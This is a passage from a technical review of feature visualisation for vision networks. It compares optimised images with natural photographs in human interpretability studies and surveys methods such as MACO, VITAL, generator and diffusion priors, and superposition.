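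In Borowski and colleagues' study, the easy units seemed to respond to clear shapes or parts of objects, while the difficult ones often had very varied reference images or gave conflicting clues. For one unit in mixed4a, eyes appeared in both the maximal and the minimal optimised images, so noticing them didn't help participants. For a unit in mixed3a, photographs plainly showed a contrast between horizontal and vertical stripes, but the lines in the optimised images seemed to run in random directions. The researchers suspected that these problems were partly caused by the diversity term and by using the same settings for every layer. If they are right, some of the gap reflects how they used the method and might shrink with better settings.

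They also admitted that they were often surprised when participants chose the correct image, and could not say how the participants had done it. High accuracy in this task therefore does not show that people can say what a unit detects.

Later, the Brendel Group replicated the main result with crowd workers on a subset of the original units, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that photographs helped more than optimised images in all nine networks they tested.

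### Matching one photograph to another

Photographs have an advantage in this task because the query images are also photographs, drawn from the same extremes of the same dataset. On their project page, Borowski and colleagues explain that the task amounts to judging which central image is more similar to the ones on the right. Suppose a unit responds to fur and most of its reference photographs show dogs on lawns. A participant can choose the query image with a dog on a lawn without working out whether the unit responds to the dog, the fur or the grass. An optimised image of fur may be more precise, but the participant has to recognise fur in a strange picture and then find it in a photograph.

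Borowski and colleagues anticipated this objection. They reply that explanations of networks are mainly meant to show what units do with natural inputs, so natural query images are the right test. They add that advocates of optimised images see it as a strength that these images are not constrained to look natural, since this supposedly lets them show more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. More precise information should have helped people predict how units respond to photographs, but the optimised images helped less than photographs did.

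The reply is convincing if the goal is to predict responses to typical photographs. It does not establish that participants knew which feature mattered, because an explanation based on the lawn works as long as the query images also have lawns. A stricter test would pair an image that has the causal feature without its usual correlate with one that has the correlate without the cause, such as the fur-textured spoon from mixed4a and a hairless dog. The Brendel Group's occlusion experiment came closer by using two copies of one photograph with different parts covered. In that experiment, photographs had no advantage over optimised images as explanations.

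Another possible reason why optimised images are less helpful is that the network processes them along different paths from photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) suggests that this happens in InceptionV1, at least for units in its last layer.

Even for photographs, 92% is a best case, because the query images came from the two extremes of the ranking. Zimmermann and colleagues found that scores fall sharply when the query images are less extreme.

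### Reasoning by elimination

Some participants in the first experiment told Borowski and colleagues about a shortcut. If one query image clearly belonged with the minimally activating references, they could rule it out and choose the other. This does not require any idea of what the unit responds to, so the second experiment included conditions without those references.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much the shortcut contributes. In a trial they give as an example, the minimally activating photographs make it easy to see that the unit is not a corn detector. That is enough to answer correctly, although it is hard to say what the strongly activating photographs have in common.

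The control experiment used trials from the nine-model study for two networks, ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, and ViT-B/32, a vision transformer with patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Photographs from the middle of the ranking, around number 25,000 of 50,000, replaced the strongly activating references. These photographs reveal little or nothing about the unit, so participants should have been right about half the time if the task measured only how well they understood the unit.

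They did better than that. For ResNet-50, 62 participants answered 60.0% of 2,480 trials correctly (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). For ViT-B/32, 46 participants answered 53.6% of 1,840 trials correctly (51.3% to 55.9%).

The shortcut matters most when comparing networks, because it raises some networks' scores more than others. Zimmermann and colleagues reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. When Colin and colleagues subtracted each network's baseline from its score, ResNet-50 had 23 points left and ViT-B/32 had 26 or 27, so the order reversed.

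Subtraction is not the only possible correction, however. Suppose that participants resort to elimination only when they do not recognise the feature. If they recognise it in a share $p$ of the trials, and elimination alone gives an accuracy of $b$, their overall score is

$$s=p+(1-p)\,b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{s-b}{1-b}.$$

This gives a near-tie, with 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32. The original three-point lead is therefore poor evidence that ResNet-50 is easier to interpret, but the near-tie depends on an assumption about how people combine the two strategies.

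The control experiment did not compare optimised images with photographs, so it leaves open which better explain the units of a single network. Elimination may well be easier with photographs. A person can recognise corn in a photograph at once, but an optimised image that minimises the same unit may be as puzzling as one that maximises it. If so, elimination accounts for part of the 19-point gap in Borowski and colleagues' second experiment. It cannot account for all of it, because photographs also did better in the two conditions that gave participants no minimal images to compare the queries with. With a single reference image, the gap was still nine points.

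### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that offer no wrong image to eliminate. They also explained features instead of single units. To find these features, they trained a sparse autoencoder on each network, a second model that rewrites a layer's activations as combinations of many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Each direction is a feature, and the researchers expect it to stand for a single concept, whereas a unit may respond to several unrelated things.

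For each feature, participants see one optimised image, nine strongly activating photographs and nine heatmaps that mark where the feature fires in those photographs. The heatmaps come from RISE, a method that covers random parts of an image and records how the feature's response changes.

In the pointing task, the participant clicks on the place in a new photograph where they expect the feature to fire. The researchers then look up the value of that photograph's heatmap at the chosen place and calculate $p$, the share of pixels with a value no higher than that. They also calculate $p_\mu$, the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

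$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu,\\[2ex] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A click on a point of mean activation scores 0.5 and a click on the peak scores 1, whether the feature is active in one small spot or across half the image. If the mean lies at the 80th percentile, for example, a click at the 90th percentile scores 0.75.

Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicking would not average 0.5 on every feature. Random clicks spread $p$ evenly between 0 and 1, so the average score is $0.75-0.5\,p_\mu$, or 0.35 in the example. The chance score therefore still varies between features, and is lowest for those with a high $p_\mu$, which typically fire in a small area.

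The heatmap is also only an estimate of where the feature fires. When the researchers rescored the same clicks using heatmaps from a different method, the networks ranked in broadly the same order, but with only six networks, the correlation between the two rankings was not statistically significant.

In the describing task, the participant writes a short description of the feature and rates their confidence from one to five. Colin and colleagues measure the description's plausibility with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. CLIP compares the description with small crops from the nine photographs, each taken around the point where the feature fires most strongly. They measure agreement by using a language model to calculate how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

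The plausibility score shares a weakness with the forced-choice task. The crops come from photographs participants have just seen, so a description of something that only accompanies the feature may still score well. If a feature detects fur and its photographs mostly show dogs, "dog" will match the crops too. The pointing task is stricter because it uses a new photograph, and a person who expects the feature to fire on a dog's nose will lose points if it fires on the fur.

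Colin and colleagues designed these tasks to compare six vision transformers, not two kinds of explanation. Every participant saw the optimised image and the photographs together, so we cannot tell from the scores which of them helped. If one group saw only optimised images and another saw only photographs, the pointing task would be a better test than the forced choice was of the older question of which kind helps more.

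### How photographs can mislead

The main weakness of photographs is still that they often show the cause of a unit's response alongside things that have no effect on it, such as the road beneath a wheel. Looking only at the strongest examples can hide such a correlation. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a model already known to have learned a bias. The examples with the highest activations did not reveal the bias, but examples from the middle of the range did. The middle range can also contain counterexamples, in which one of two things that usually occur together appears without the other. In the paper, retraining models with such counterexamples improved their performance on the groups that break the pattern. Displaying only the top nine images therefore leaves out some of the dataset's useful variety.

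The top examples also depend on which dataset the researcher searches. Some of the clearest evidence comes from a study of text, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in the last layer of the language model BERT. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels mostly described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Any one of these lists would have suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings have nothing obvious in common. The 25 neurons in the study showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

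Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked at random directions in BERT's activations, which have no particular reason to be meaningful. Annotators agreed that 82% of the lists of top sentences for random directions contained a pattern, compared with 80% for neurons and 14% for sentences chosen at random. They suggest that this is partly because BERT represents similar sentences with similar activations. The sentences furthest along any direction are then likely to be close neighbours, and so to resemble one another. If this is right, a coherent set of top examples is weak evidence that a neuron has a single meaning.

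Image networks may suffer less from this problem. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions in InceptionV1 were interpretable less often than single units, whereas in BERT the two hardly differed. But the forced-choice experiments cannot rule out a similar illusion. Borowski and colleagues took both reference and query photographs from the ImageNet validation set, so participants could have scored well using explanations that hold only for ImageNet.

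### Patches instead of photographs

For some features, a whole photograph is too large to show clearly what they respond to. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* applied sparse autoencoders to every layer of three vision transformers and found early features that fire in a single patch. Two of these networks divide a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16, so one patch is about half a percent of the picture. A person who looks at the top photographs for such a feature may search for a common subject when there is none.

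The paper adapts a method from research on language models, where researchers commonly show the words, or parts of words, that activate a feature most. It displays the most strongly activating patches together with the photographs and their class labels. Early features that had seemed impossible to interpret then turned out to respond to consistent patterns. For example, one feature in the first layer responds to an L-shaped corner only if the corner lines up with the grid of patches rather than being split across several of them. This pattern would have been hard to see from whole photographs alone.

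Showing patches also removes much of the surrounding scene and some of the misleading correlations. The lost context is likely to matter more in deeper layers, where features rely more on it. The paper describes a feature that responds to the foreheads of various animals, and a forehead may be hard to recognise in a square of 16 by 16 pixels. This is presumably why the display still includes the photographs.

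The evidence that patches help comes mostly from the researchers' own experience of annotating about 6,600 features. They also asked 16 non-specialists to rate whether individual features and units were interpretable, but the raters saw the same kind of display throughout, so their ratings do not measure how much the patches helped. The raters also did not have to predict anything, unlike participants in the forced-choice task.

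The researchers also considered optimised images but left them out, citing Borowski and colleagues as one reason. That experiment compared optimised images with whole photographs in InceptionV1, so it supports the choice only indirectly. The whole photographs did well there, but they too are uninformative for a feature that fires in a single patch.

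## The case that better optimisation solves the problem

Borowski and colleagues compared photographs with images from the 2017 procedure, which researchers had tuned mainly on InceptionV1. The procedure's poor results, especially on newer networks, could therefore come from the way it searches for an image rather than from the units. Several groups have taken this view and built better search methods. Most of these methods rely more on real photographs than the 2017 procedure did, which makes the images easier to interpret but makes it harder to tell how much of an image comes from the unit.

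### Excess fine detail in a vision transformer

Fel, Boissin and colleagues give the most specific diagnosis in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023). They used the standard method on a vision transformer to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They then compared the average strength of low and high spatial frequencies (coarse and fine detail) in these images with that in ImageNet's training photographs. The optimised images had far more energy at high frequencies. They did not see this excess in two older networks, LeNet and VGG.

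The standard method slows the growth of high frequencies but sets no limit on it. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had already noted that methods of this kind still let high frequencies form when the gradient consistently favours them. Fel and colleagues suggest that this slowing is no longer enough in very deep networks, and report that the method fails on modern networks however many random shifts and rotations one adds.

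Their measurement establishes the excess, but it does not show that depth causes it, since a vision transformer differs from VGG in much more than depth. The failure may also be less complete than they suggest. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi ran a similar frequency-based method on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. The images from all four networks showed red and black spots for the class "ladybug" and orange and black wings for "monarch butterfly". The transformer's images were more abstract and lacked clear boundaries. These are the researchers' own impressions, and they did not test whether other people could interpret the images.

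### Fixing the strength of every wave

The remedy that Fel and colleagues propose is called MACO, short for magnitude constrained optimisation. It relies on the fact that each wave in an image has two properties. Its magnitude $r$ is how strong it is, and its phase $\varphi$ is where its crests fall. An edge appears where the crests of many waves line up, so phase carries most of the information about shapes. Experiments on human vision have found that people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO therefore fixes the magnitudes at natural values and lets the optimiser change only the phases:

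$$\varphi^*=\arg\max_{\varphi}\;\mathbb{E}_t\Big[a_u\big(t(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big],\qquad r=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of natural images, $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform and $t$ is a random transformation. The procedure has five steps:

1. Average the magnitude of every wave over a large set of photographs. This is necessary only once.
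2. Choose random phases and combine them with the fixed magnitudes to build an image.
3. Add a little random noise, cut out a random crop that covers about a quarter of the image on average, and enlarge it to the network's input size.
4. Compute the activation and its gradient with respect to the phases, and take a step.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, keeping the updated phases, for 256 steps in total.

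In 2009, Erhan and colleagues fixed the overall strength of the image. MACO fixes the strength of each wave separately, so the optimiser cannot strengthen the fine waves. It can still arrange them badly, but the crops and noise reduce the reward for arrangements that work only at one exact position.

MACO also produces a transparency map with almost no extra computation, because calculating the gradient for the phases already requires the gradient for the pixels. It stores these pixel gradients at every step, averages them, and fades out the regions where they were small. This partly addresses an old problem with optimised images, that viewers cannot tell which parts of the picture mattered. However, the map shows where the activation was sensitive to changes during the optimisation, which is not quite the same as how much each region contributes to the final activation.

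### What MACO gains and what it costs

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the standard method on 500 images per network, each optimised for one ImageNet class. The first measure in the table is an image's distance from real photographs of its class, measured in the network's intermediate layers. The second, FID, compares the whole set of synthetic images with a set of photographs. Lower scores are better on both. The third is how often another classifier, VGG16, assigned the image to the intended class.

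| Network | Distance from class photographs (standard / MACO) | FID (standard / MACO) | VGG16 accuracy (standard / MACO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1,815 / 1,473 | 250 / 231 | 30% / 64% |
| ViT | 1,817 / 1,097 | 258 / 242 | 30% / 50% |
| ResNetV2 | 1,837 / 1,248 | 318 / 313 | 20% / 90% |

The first two measures give higher scores to images that resemble photographs, and MACO gives its images a natural spectrum by design, so an improvement there is not surprising. The improvement on the third is more impressive because VGG16 was not used to make the images. But the third measure favours features that different classifiers share. If a network recognised a class by a feature that other classifiers don't use, an accurate picture of that feature would score badly.

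The researchers acknowledge that none of these scores shows that the images help people, and they ran a separate human experiment in which MACO did better than the standard method. The scores also apply only to class outputs. The paper includes MACO images for channels inside a transformer, but no scores for them.

The researchers also removed parts of each method in turn and recorded the class score that the resulting images achieved on FlexiViT.

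| Version | FID | Class score |
|---|---|---|
| MACO, complete | 211 | 5.1 |
| MACO without map or crops | 299 | 8.2 |
| MACO without map, crops or noise | 325 | 11.7 |
| Standard method, complete | 259 | 3.2 |
| Standard method without random transformations | 313 | 12.4 |

Within each method, realism trades off against activation. Removing the crops and noise more than doubles the class score but makes the images much less natural. So the most natural image a method can produce activates the unit much less than the image that activates it most.

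MACO's images are more natural than the standard ones and also activate the class unit more strongly, so there is no such trade-off between the two complete methods. This is the paper's best support for the view that the 2017 procedure was at fault, because if that procedure had already been doing as well as possible, making the images more realistic would have reduced activation.

MACO's fixed magnitudes exclude some images. A picture filled with regular stripes has most of its energy in a few waves, while the average over many photographs spreads energy smoothly across all waves. MACO therefore cannot produce the striped picture, even if the unit responds to it most. Fel and colleagues similarly write that an informative image, especially one that reveals a spurious feature, may need to depart from the natural spectrum.

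### Matching activations instead of maximising them

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found that MACO still produced highly repetitive patterns on modern networks. Their method records the activations that a set of real reference images produces in several layers. It then searches for a synthetic image that produces a similar distribution of activations, rather than one that maximises the activation.

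To compare two distributions, VITAL sorts them. Suppose a channel has $P$ positions. The method lists the synthetic image's activations at those positions from smallest to largest and does the same for every reference image. It then averages the reference lists rank by rank and adds up the squared differences:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SM}}=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{C_l P_l}\sum_{c=1}^{C_l}\sum_{k=1}^{P_l}\Big(z^{\,l,c}_{(k)}-\bar z^{\,l,c}_{(k)}\Big)^2.$$

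Here $z^{\,l,c}_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest activation of channel $c$ in layer $l$ for the synthetic image, $\bar z^{\,l,c}_{(k)}$ is the average of that value over the reference images, and $C_l$ is the number of channels in the layer. Two small penalties on the pixels remove leftover noise.

Suppose a channel detects eyes and has four positions. A reference photograph with one eye gives the activations 0, 0, 0 and 8. A synthetic image with an eye in every position gives 8, 8, 8 and 8, so three of the four ranks differ by 8 and the mean squared difference is 48. The optimiser will weaken three of the eyes. Activation maximisation would keep all four, since they raise the channel's average.

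The method matches how much of a feature is present but not where it is, so the loss is zero even if the synthetic image has a single eye in a different place from the photograph. This probably explains some of its failures. Görgün and colleagues report that it handles complex spatial arrangements poorly, such as those of ambulances, and that it produced a Persian cat with an unrealistic structure.

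When the target is a class, the method uses 50 random photographs of that class as reference images. When the target is a unit inside the network, the reference images are natural exemplars, the 50 patches cut from training photographs that activate the unit most, each from a different photograph.

Patches can contain irrelevant features too. If most birds in the training set stand on grass, patches that activate a beak detector will also activate grass detectors, and matching those activations would put grass in the picture. To avoid this, VITAL uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the target unit to estimate how much each earlier activation contributed to its response. VITAL multiplies every activation by this estimate before matching, so grass activations that contribute nothing to the beak detector get a weight near zero.

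This weighting is an advance on showing the patches alone, because it uses the network's connections to separate causes from correlates. However, the researchers use it by default only for units inside the network. When they tried it on class outputs, the image for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, concentrated on the cap and lost the stem. They describe this as a trade-off between images that people understand easily and images that are faithful to the network's reasoning, and their standard class images are the easily understood kind.

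Without relevance weights, the loss for those class images contains no term for the class unit. The class affects the result only through the choice of photographs, so an image for the mushroom class shows the features that the network's layers detect in photographs of mushrooms, whether or not the network uses those features to recognise a mushroom.

### VITAL's benchmark results

Görgün and colleagues tested class images on five networks. One of their measures was whether CLIP, which was not used to make the images, could identify the intended class from the 1,000 classes.

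| Network | Standard method | MACO | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.7% | 12.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.8% | 7.2% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 4.9% | 9.3% | 58.7% | 70.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | 1.7% | 3.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L/32 | 10.3% | 17.5% | 56.0% | 65.8% |

VITAL's images are much more recognisable. But a high score on this measure doesn't show that an image explains the network, because photographs of the class, in the last column, score about as well as VITAL's best images and contain no information about the network.

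The researchers also tested how much the results depend on the reference images. For ResNet-50, adding 20 photographs of other classes to the reference set lowered CLIP's accuracy from 66.6% to 47.3%. When they chose the reference images at random, regardless of class, the visualisations lost all coherence.

Two of the other results are better evidence of whether the older methods optimise well. First, Görgün and colleagues gave each class image back to the network used to produce it. VITAL's images got the right label at least 99.8% of the time on four of the networks and 89.6% on the fifth. MACO's accuracy ranged from 9% to 66% and the standard method's from 16% to 60%, although both methods explicitly maximise the class score. One likely reason is that raising the score of one class can raise a similar class's score even more. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* gives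 the example of the hartebeest and the impala, two antelopes. But that would not explain the images that contain features unrelated to the class, which the researchers also found.

Second, they compared synthetic images for 90 units inside ResNet-50 with the 50 photographs that activate each unit most. Their score can be read as the chance that a synthetic image activates the unit more strongly than one of those photographs. The score was 31% for the standard method, 26% for MACO and 56% for VITAL.

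The first two methods are designed to produce strong activations, yet they usually produced weaker ones than a photograph did. In Borowski and colleagues' study of InceptionV1, by contrast, optimised images produced much stronger activations than the top photographs. If the figures for ResNet-50 are representative, the older methods often fail to find strongly activating images for that network, regardless of whether the images are legible. The figures may partly reflect settings, however, because Görgün and colleagues ran MACO at 224 by 224 pixels for this comparison, whereas Fel and colleagues had used images of 512 by 512.

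### VITAL's user studies

The first of two user studies had 58 participants and three parts. In the first part, participants saw the names of ten classes and rated from one to five how well images from different methods fitted each one. In the second, they saw real patches that activate each of ten units inside the network and rated how well images from VITAL and MACO matched them. In the third, they saw an image without a label and described it in a word or short phrase. A language model then measured how close the description was to the true class name.

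VITAL did best in all three. In the third, the typical similarity of its descriptions was more than 0.2 higher than for the other methods, on a scale where 1 means identical. At the fifth percentile, its similarity was almost 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for the others.

The second part is weak evidence because VITAL makes its images by imitating such patches, so we would expect people to see the resemblance. The third part is much stronger because participants had nothing to match the image to. But it measures whether people can name the class, which is already known for a class unit. The open question is which features of the class the network relies on.

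The second study addressed this question more directly, using the Brendel Group's task with two partly covered copies of one photograph. It tested 42 participants on four class units and nine units inside ResNet-50. For the class units, VITAL and DeepInversion, an earlier method that also matches feature statistics, scored 100%, while MACO scored 93% and the standard method 90%. For the other units, VITAL scored 95%, MACO 89% and the standard method 87%.

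These percentages are consistent with each method receiving 126 answers for the units inside the network, which would mean 120 correct answers for VITAL, 112 for MACO and 110 for the standard method. VITAL's lead of eight to ten answers, spread over nine units, is a small basis for ranking the methods. The task also seems to have been unusually easy, since people who saw standard optimised images reached only 67% in the Brendel Group's experiment. Neither study had a group that saw only the reference patches, so neither can show whether VITAL's images explain a unit better than the photographs they are based on.

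### Letting a generator draw the image

VITAL chooses new photographs for every target. A learned prior uses photographs earlier, to train a second network that can draw realistic images. In Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, that second network is a generator $G$, which turns a code $y$ of 4,096 numbers into a picture. Its designers had trained it to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations of a late layer in CaffeNet, an eight-layer classifier. To explain a unit, the optimiser changes the code instead of the pixels:

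$$y^*=\arg\max_y\big(a_u(G(y))-\lambda\|y\|\big).$$

Changing one number in the generator's input code alters many pixels together, which keeps the picture coherent. The generator rarely produces noise, so noise is hard for the optimisation to reach. The resulting pictures looked almost like photographs.

Unlike most later work, this paper tested directly whether the pictures came from the unit or the prior. Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks on 2,000 classes each, half of them ordinary ImageNet classes and half containing altered copies of the photographs. They shuffled the quarters of each copy for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the copies for the third. They then used the same generator throughout. The pictures for units of the shuffled classes showed cut-up objects, those for the recoloured classes had the wrong colours, and those for the blurred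 classes had washed-out detail.

A prior that always forced images to look like normal photographs could not have produced these results. The experiment therefore shows that large, systematic oddities in what a unit has learned can still appear in visualisations made with a prior. It does not rule out that the prior also adds details that don't affect the unit's activation.

In the same paper, the researchers argue that if an image for the class "lawn mower" contains grass, one can be more confident that the unit pays attention to grass. The argument is sound when the optimiser works on pixels, but weaker with a generator that learned to draw from ImageNet photographs. If lawn mowers in those photographs usually stand on grass, the generator may draw them that way by default, even if the unit does not respond to grass.

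Other results suggest that the generator shaped the pictures. The pictures were best for CaffeNet, whose activations the generator had been trained to invert, worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for ResNet-50. Nguyen and colleagues thought the decline might be due to the other networks' differences from CaffeNet, but they could not rule out that greater depth weakened the gradient. The method also produced poor images of human and animal faces, so a poor picture for a face detector would be better evidence of the generator's limits than of what the unit detects.

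*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* adds that the pictures for a unit varied little and resembled the nine real photographs that activated it most. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had predicted something like this, writing that optimisation with a strong model of real data becomes similar to searching the dataset. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016) increased the variety by also adding a learned prior on the code, and produced pictures for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

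### Diffusion models and prompts

Later work replaced such generators with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps until a realistic picture remains. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) optimises the text prompt given to one such model, Stable Diffusion. A language model fills the gaps in a fixed sentence, Stable Diffusion generates an image from that sentence, and the gradient of the target unit's activation flows back through both models to change which words fill the gaps. This process needs no photographs, although Stable Diffusion was trained on enormous numbers of them.

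Comparing optimised prompts with simpler ones helps in judging how much the unit contributes. Carnemolla and colleagues chose 15 ImageNet classes that a classifier recognises by the object's own features and 15 that it recognises by incidental features, such as the background. They generated 100 images for each class and counted how many activated the class. For the first 15 classes, optimised prompts succeeded 88% of the time and prompts with just the class name 86%. For the other 15, optimised prompts succeeded 63% of the time and class-name prompts 43%.

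When a class unit responds to what its name suggests, Stable Diffusion can draw a suitable picture without any information from the network. The optimisation contributes more when the network relies on something unexpected, which is also when an explanation is most useful. Results varied widely from class to class, so the size of this contribution is uncertain.

The researchers also deliberately started the method from the wrong word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", and it still recovered features of the right class. This shows that the starting prompt does not determine the result, but it does not show what Stable Diffusion adds to the picture for any given word.

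Searching through prompts is more obviously limiting for units inside a network. Many of these units respond to textures or shapes that have no common name, and the search can only find pictures that words can describe.

### The smallest departure from natural images

Zhou, Luo and colleagues, in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to settle by a general principle how far an explanation should depart from natural images. They argue that one should look for a whole distribution of images instead of a single best image. Let $p$ be the distribution of natural images and $s(x)$ the activation for image $x$. Among all distributions whose average activation is at least $m$, they choose the $q$ that is closest to $p$:

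$$\min_q\ \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[s(x)]\ge m,$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log(q(x)/p(x))]$ measures how far $q$ departs from $p$. The solution is

$$q_\beta(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)},$$

where $Z(\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one and $\beta$ depends on $m$. With $\beta=0$, this is simply the distribution of natural images. As $\beta$ grows, images that activate the unit strongly become more and more common, until only the most extreme remain.

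The researchers object to ordinary activation maximisation because it searches for a single peak, and in a high-dimensional space a peak can be unlike almost everything around it. For example, if every pixel value in a random noise image follows a bell curve centred on grey, the most probable image is plain grey, but practically no image drawn from that distribution is plain grey.

Their method, EnergyDPS, samples images from $q_\beta$ using a diffusion model without prompts. At each step, the model predicts the finished picture, and EnergyDPS computes how that picture would have to change to raise the activation. It then nudges the unfinished picture in that direction.

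They tested EnergyDPS on features that a sparse autoencoder variant had found in DINOv3, a vision network that learned from images without text. For 100 random features, they tuned EnergyDPS, MACO and an earlier prompt-based method, DiffExplainer, to reach activations similar to those of the four photographs that activated each feature most. Four people and two AI models then saw sets of four images, without knowing which method had made them, and rated from one to four how clearly each set expressed a common concept. The people gave EnergyDPS an average of 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer. The raters' descriptions of EnergyDPS images also agreed with each other slightly more than their descriptions of the other methods' images did.

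Matching the activations makes this a fairer comparison than most. But raters judged only whether the images had a clear common concept, and nobody checked whether that concept was the one the feature responds to. Nobody rated the top photographs either.

The principle has a further consequence for the causal argument in favour of optimised images. The factor $e^{\beta s(x)}$ depends only on the activation, so among images with the same activation $t$, the proportions do not change:

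$$q_\beta(x\mid s(x)=t)=p(x\mid s(x)=t).$$

Suppose that a unit responds only to wheels, and that 90% of the natural images with a given activation also show a road. Then 90% of the images with that activation in $q_\beta$ will also show a road. The unit does not respond to roads, but removing them would depart unnecessarily from natural images, which the principle forbids. A perfect version of EnergyDPS would in effect generate unlimited new photographs with the same misleading correlations as existing ones.

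The method still has some use, because an endless supply of images would include rare cases that no finite dataset contains, such as another spoon that looks like fur. But it gives up the main advantage that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert claimed for optimisation. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that a preference for natural images may hide unnatural evidence that matters to the network.

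### Rivals to photographs or summaries of them

The methods in this section use natural images to very different extents. MACO takes one set of wave magnitudes from a dataset and uses it for every unit. Like the 2017 regularisers, these magnitudes cannot supply the content of a picture. A MACO image can therefore still show something different from a unit's natural exemplars, which makes it a competing explanation of the unit.

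For units inside a network, VITAL instead starts with the exemplars and produces an image with the features they share, weighted by relevance. If none of the 50 patches contains a flower, the image is unlikely to show that the unit also responds to flowers. VITAL is therefore better seen as a way to summarise natural exemplars than as an alternative to them. A summary could still be useful, because 50 patches take time to compare and may all contain the same irrelevant grass. Testing this would require showing one group of people the patches and another the VITAL image, then asking both to predict the unit's responses to new images.

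Learned priors fall between the two. They do not need exemplars for the particular unit, but they encode in detail which things usually appear together. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which studies features inside diffusion models, goes further and starts the optimisation from an image that already shows the effect of strengthening the feature. This presumably helps the optimiser, but some of the final content may have been there from the start.

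Modern networks seem not to need so much help. Jensen (2026), in *Playing with Vision Embeddings*, made images for about 12,000 sparse-autoencoder directions in a small version of DINOv3 without an image generator trained on photographs. An untrained network produces the pixels, and the optimisation applies the same kinds of random crops and alterations used in DINOv3's training. The published examples include recognisable corn kernels and triumphal arches.

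The method also tries to make the network's overall description of the image, a list of 384 numbers, point in the chosen direction, rather than raising one activation without limit. Unrelated content tends to turn the list away from that direction, so optimisation favours images without it. Jensen warns that the pictures are too saturated and often duplicate or misplace objects, probably because of the method. These are one person's examples from the network's final output, and they weren't tested on other people, but they count against the idea that only a strong prior can make a modern vision transformer's features legible.

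Better optimisation still cannot produce a single clear picture of a unit that does not respond to a single clear thing. Nguyen and colleagues found a mild form of this problem. For some classes, their method produced patches of fur instead of a whole animal. Very few of the training photographs for those classes showed the complete object in a standard pose (2% for school buses and 3% for tabby cats, compared with 31% for table lamps). When the researchers moved the standard views into separate classes and trained a new network, the same method produced whole buses and cats for the new classes. The earlier pictures were incoherent because the training photographs were so varied, not because of the optimiser.

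Görgün and colleagues found more extreme cases in ResNet-50. One channel responds to both burritos and dogs' bodies, and another to mattresses and racing cars. VITAL can produce a clean image of each concept, but only after a clustering algorithm sorts the channel's top patches into groups.

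## The case that the units or the network are at fault

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that unit 55 of mixed4e, the seventh Inception module in InceptionV1, resembles the burrito-and-dog channel found much later in ResNet-50. Its optimised images, made with the diversity term, show cats, foxes and cars. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds strongly to several things that seem unrelated. If such a unit really has no single meaning, an accurate picture of it will be a jumble or will show only one of its meanings. Photographs have a milder form of this problem, because each one is easy to recognise but the set does not explain why the unit responds to both cats and cars.

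The last module, mixed5b, seemed to be full of such units. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* describes the module's optimised images as "mostly nonsensical collages" and says its units no longer seem to correspond to meaningful ideas. Many researchers concluded that the units were at fault rather than the pictures, but they now disagree about why the units look so mixed.

### More features than units

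The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has units, so that features have to share. Let $f_k(x)$ be the strength of feature $k$ in image $x$, and let $d_k$ be a direction of length one in the space of the layer's activations. The hypothesis is that the layer's activations are approximately

$$h(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{m} f_k(x)\,d_k .$$

A layer with $n$ units has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another. If $m$ is larger than $n$, some directions must overlap, and a later layer that measures feature $j$ along its direction gets

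$$d_j\cdot h=f_j+\sum_{k\neq j} f_k\,(d_j\cdot d_k).$$

The sum on the right is interference from other features. It stays small if most features are absent from most images. Cat faces and car fronts rarely appear in the same photograph, so one unit could respond to both with little interference, and the layer's other units could distinguish them.

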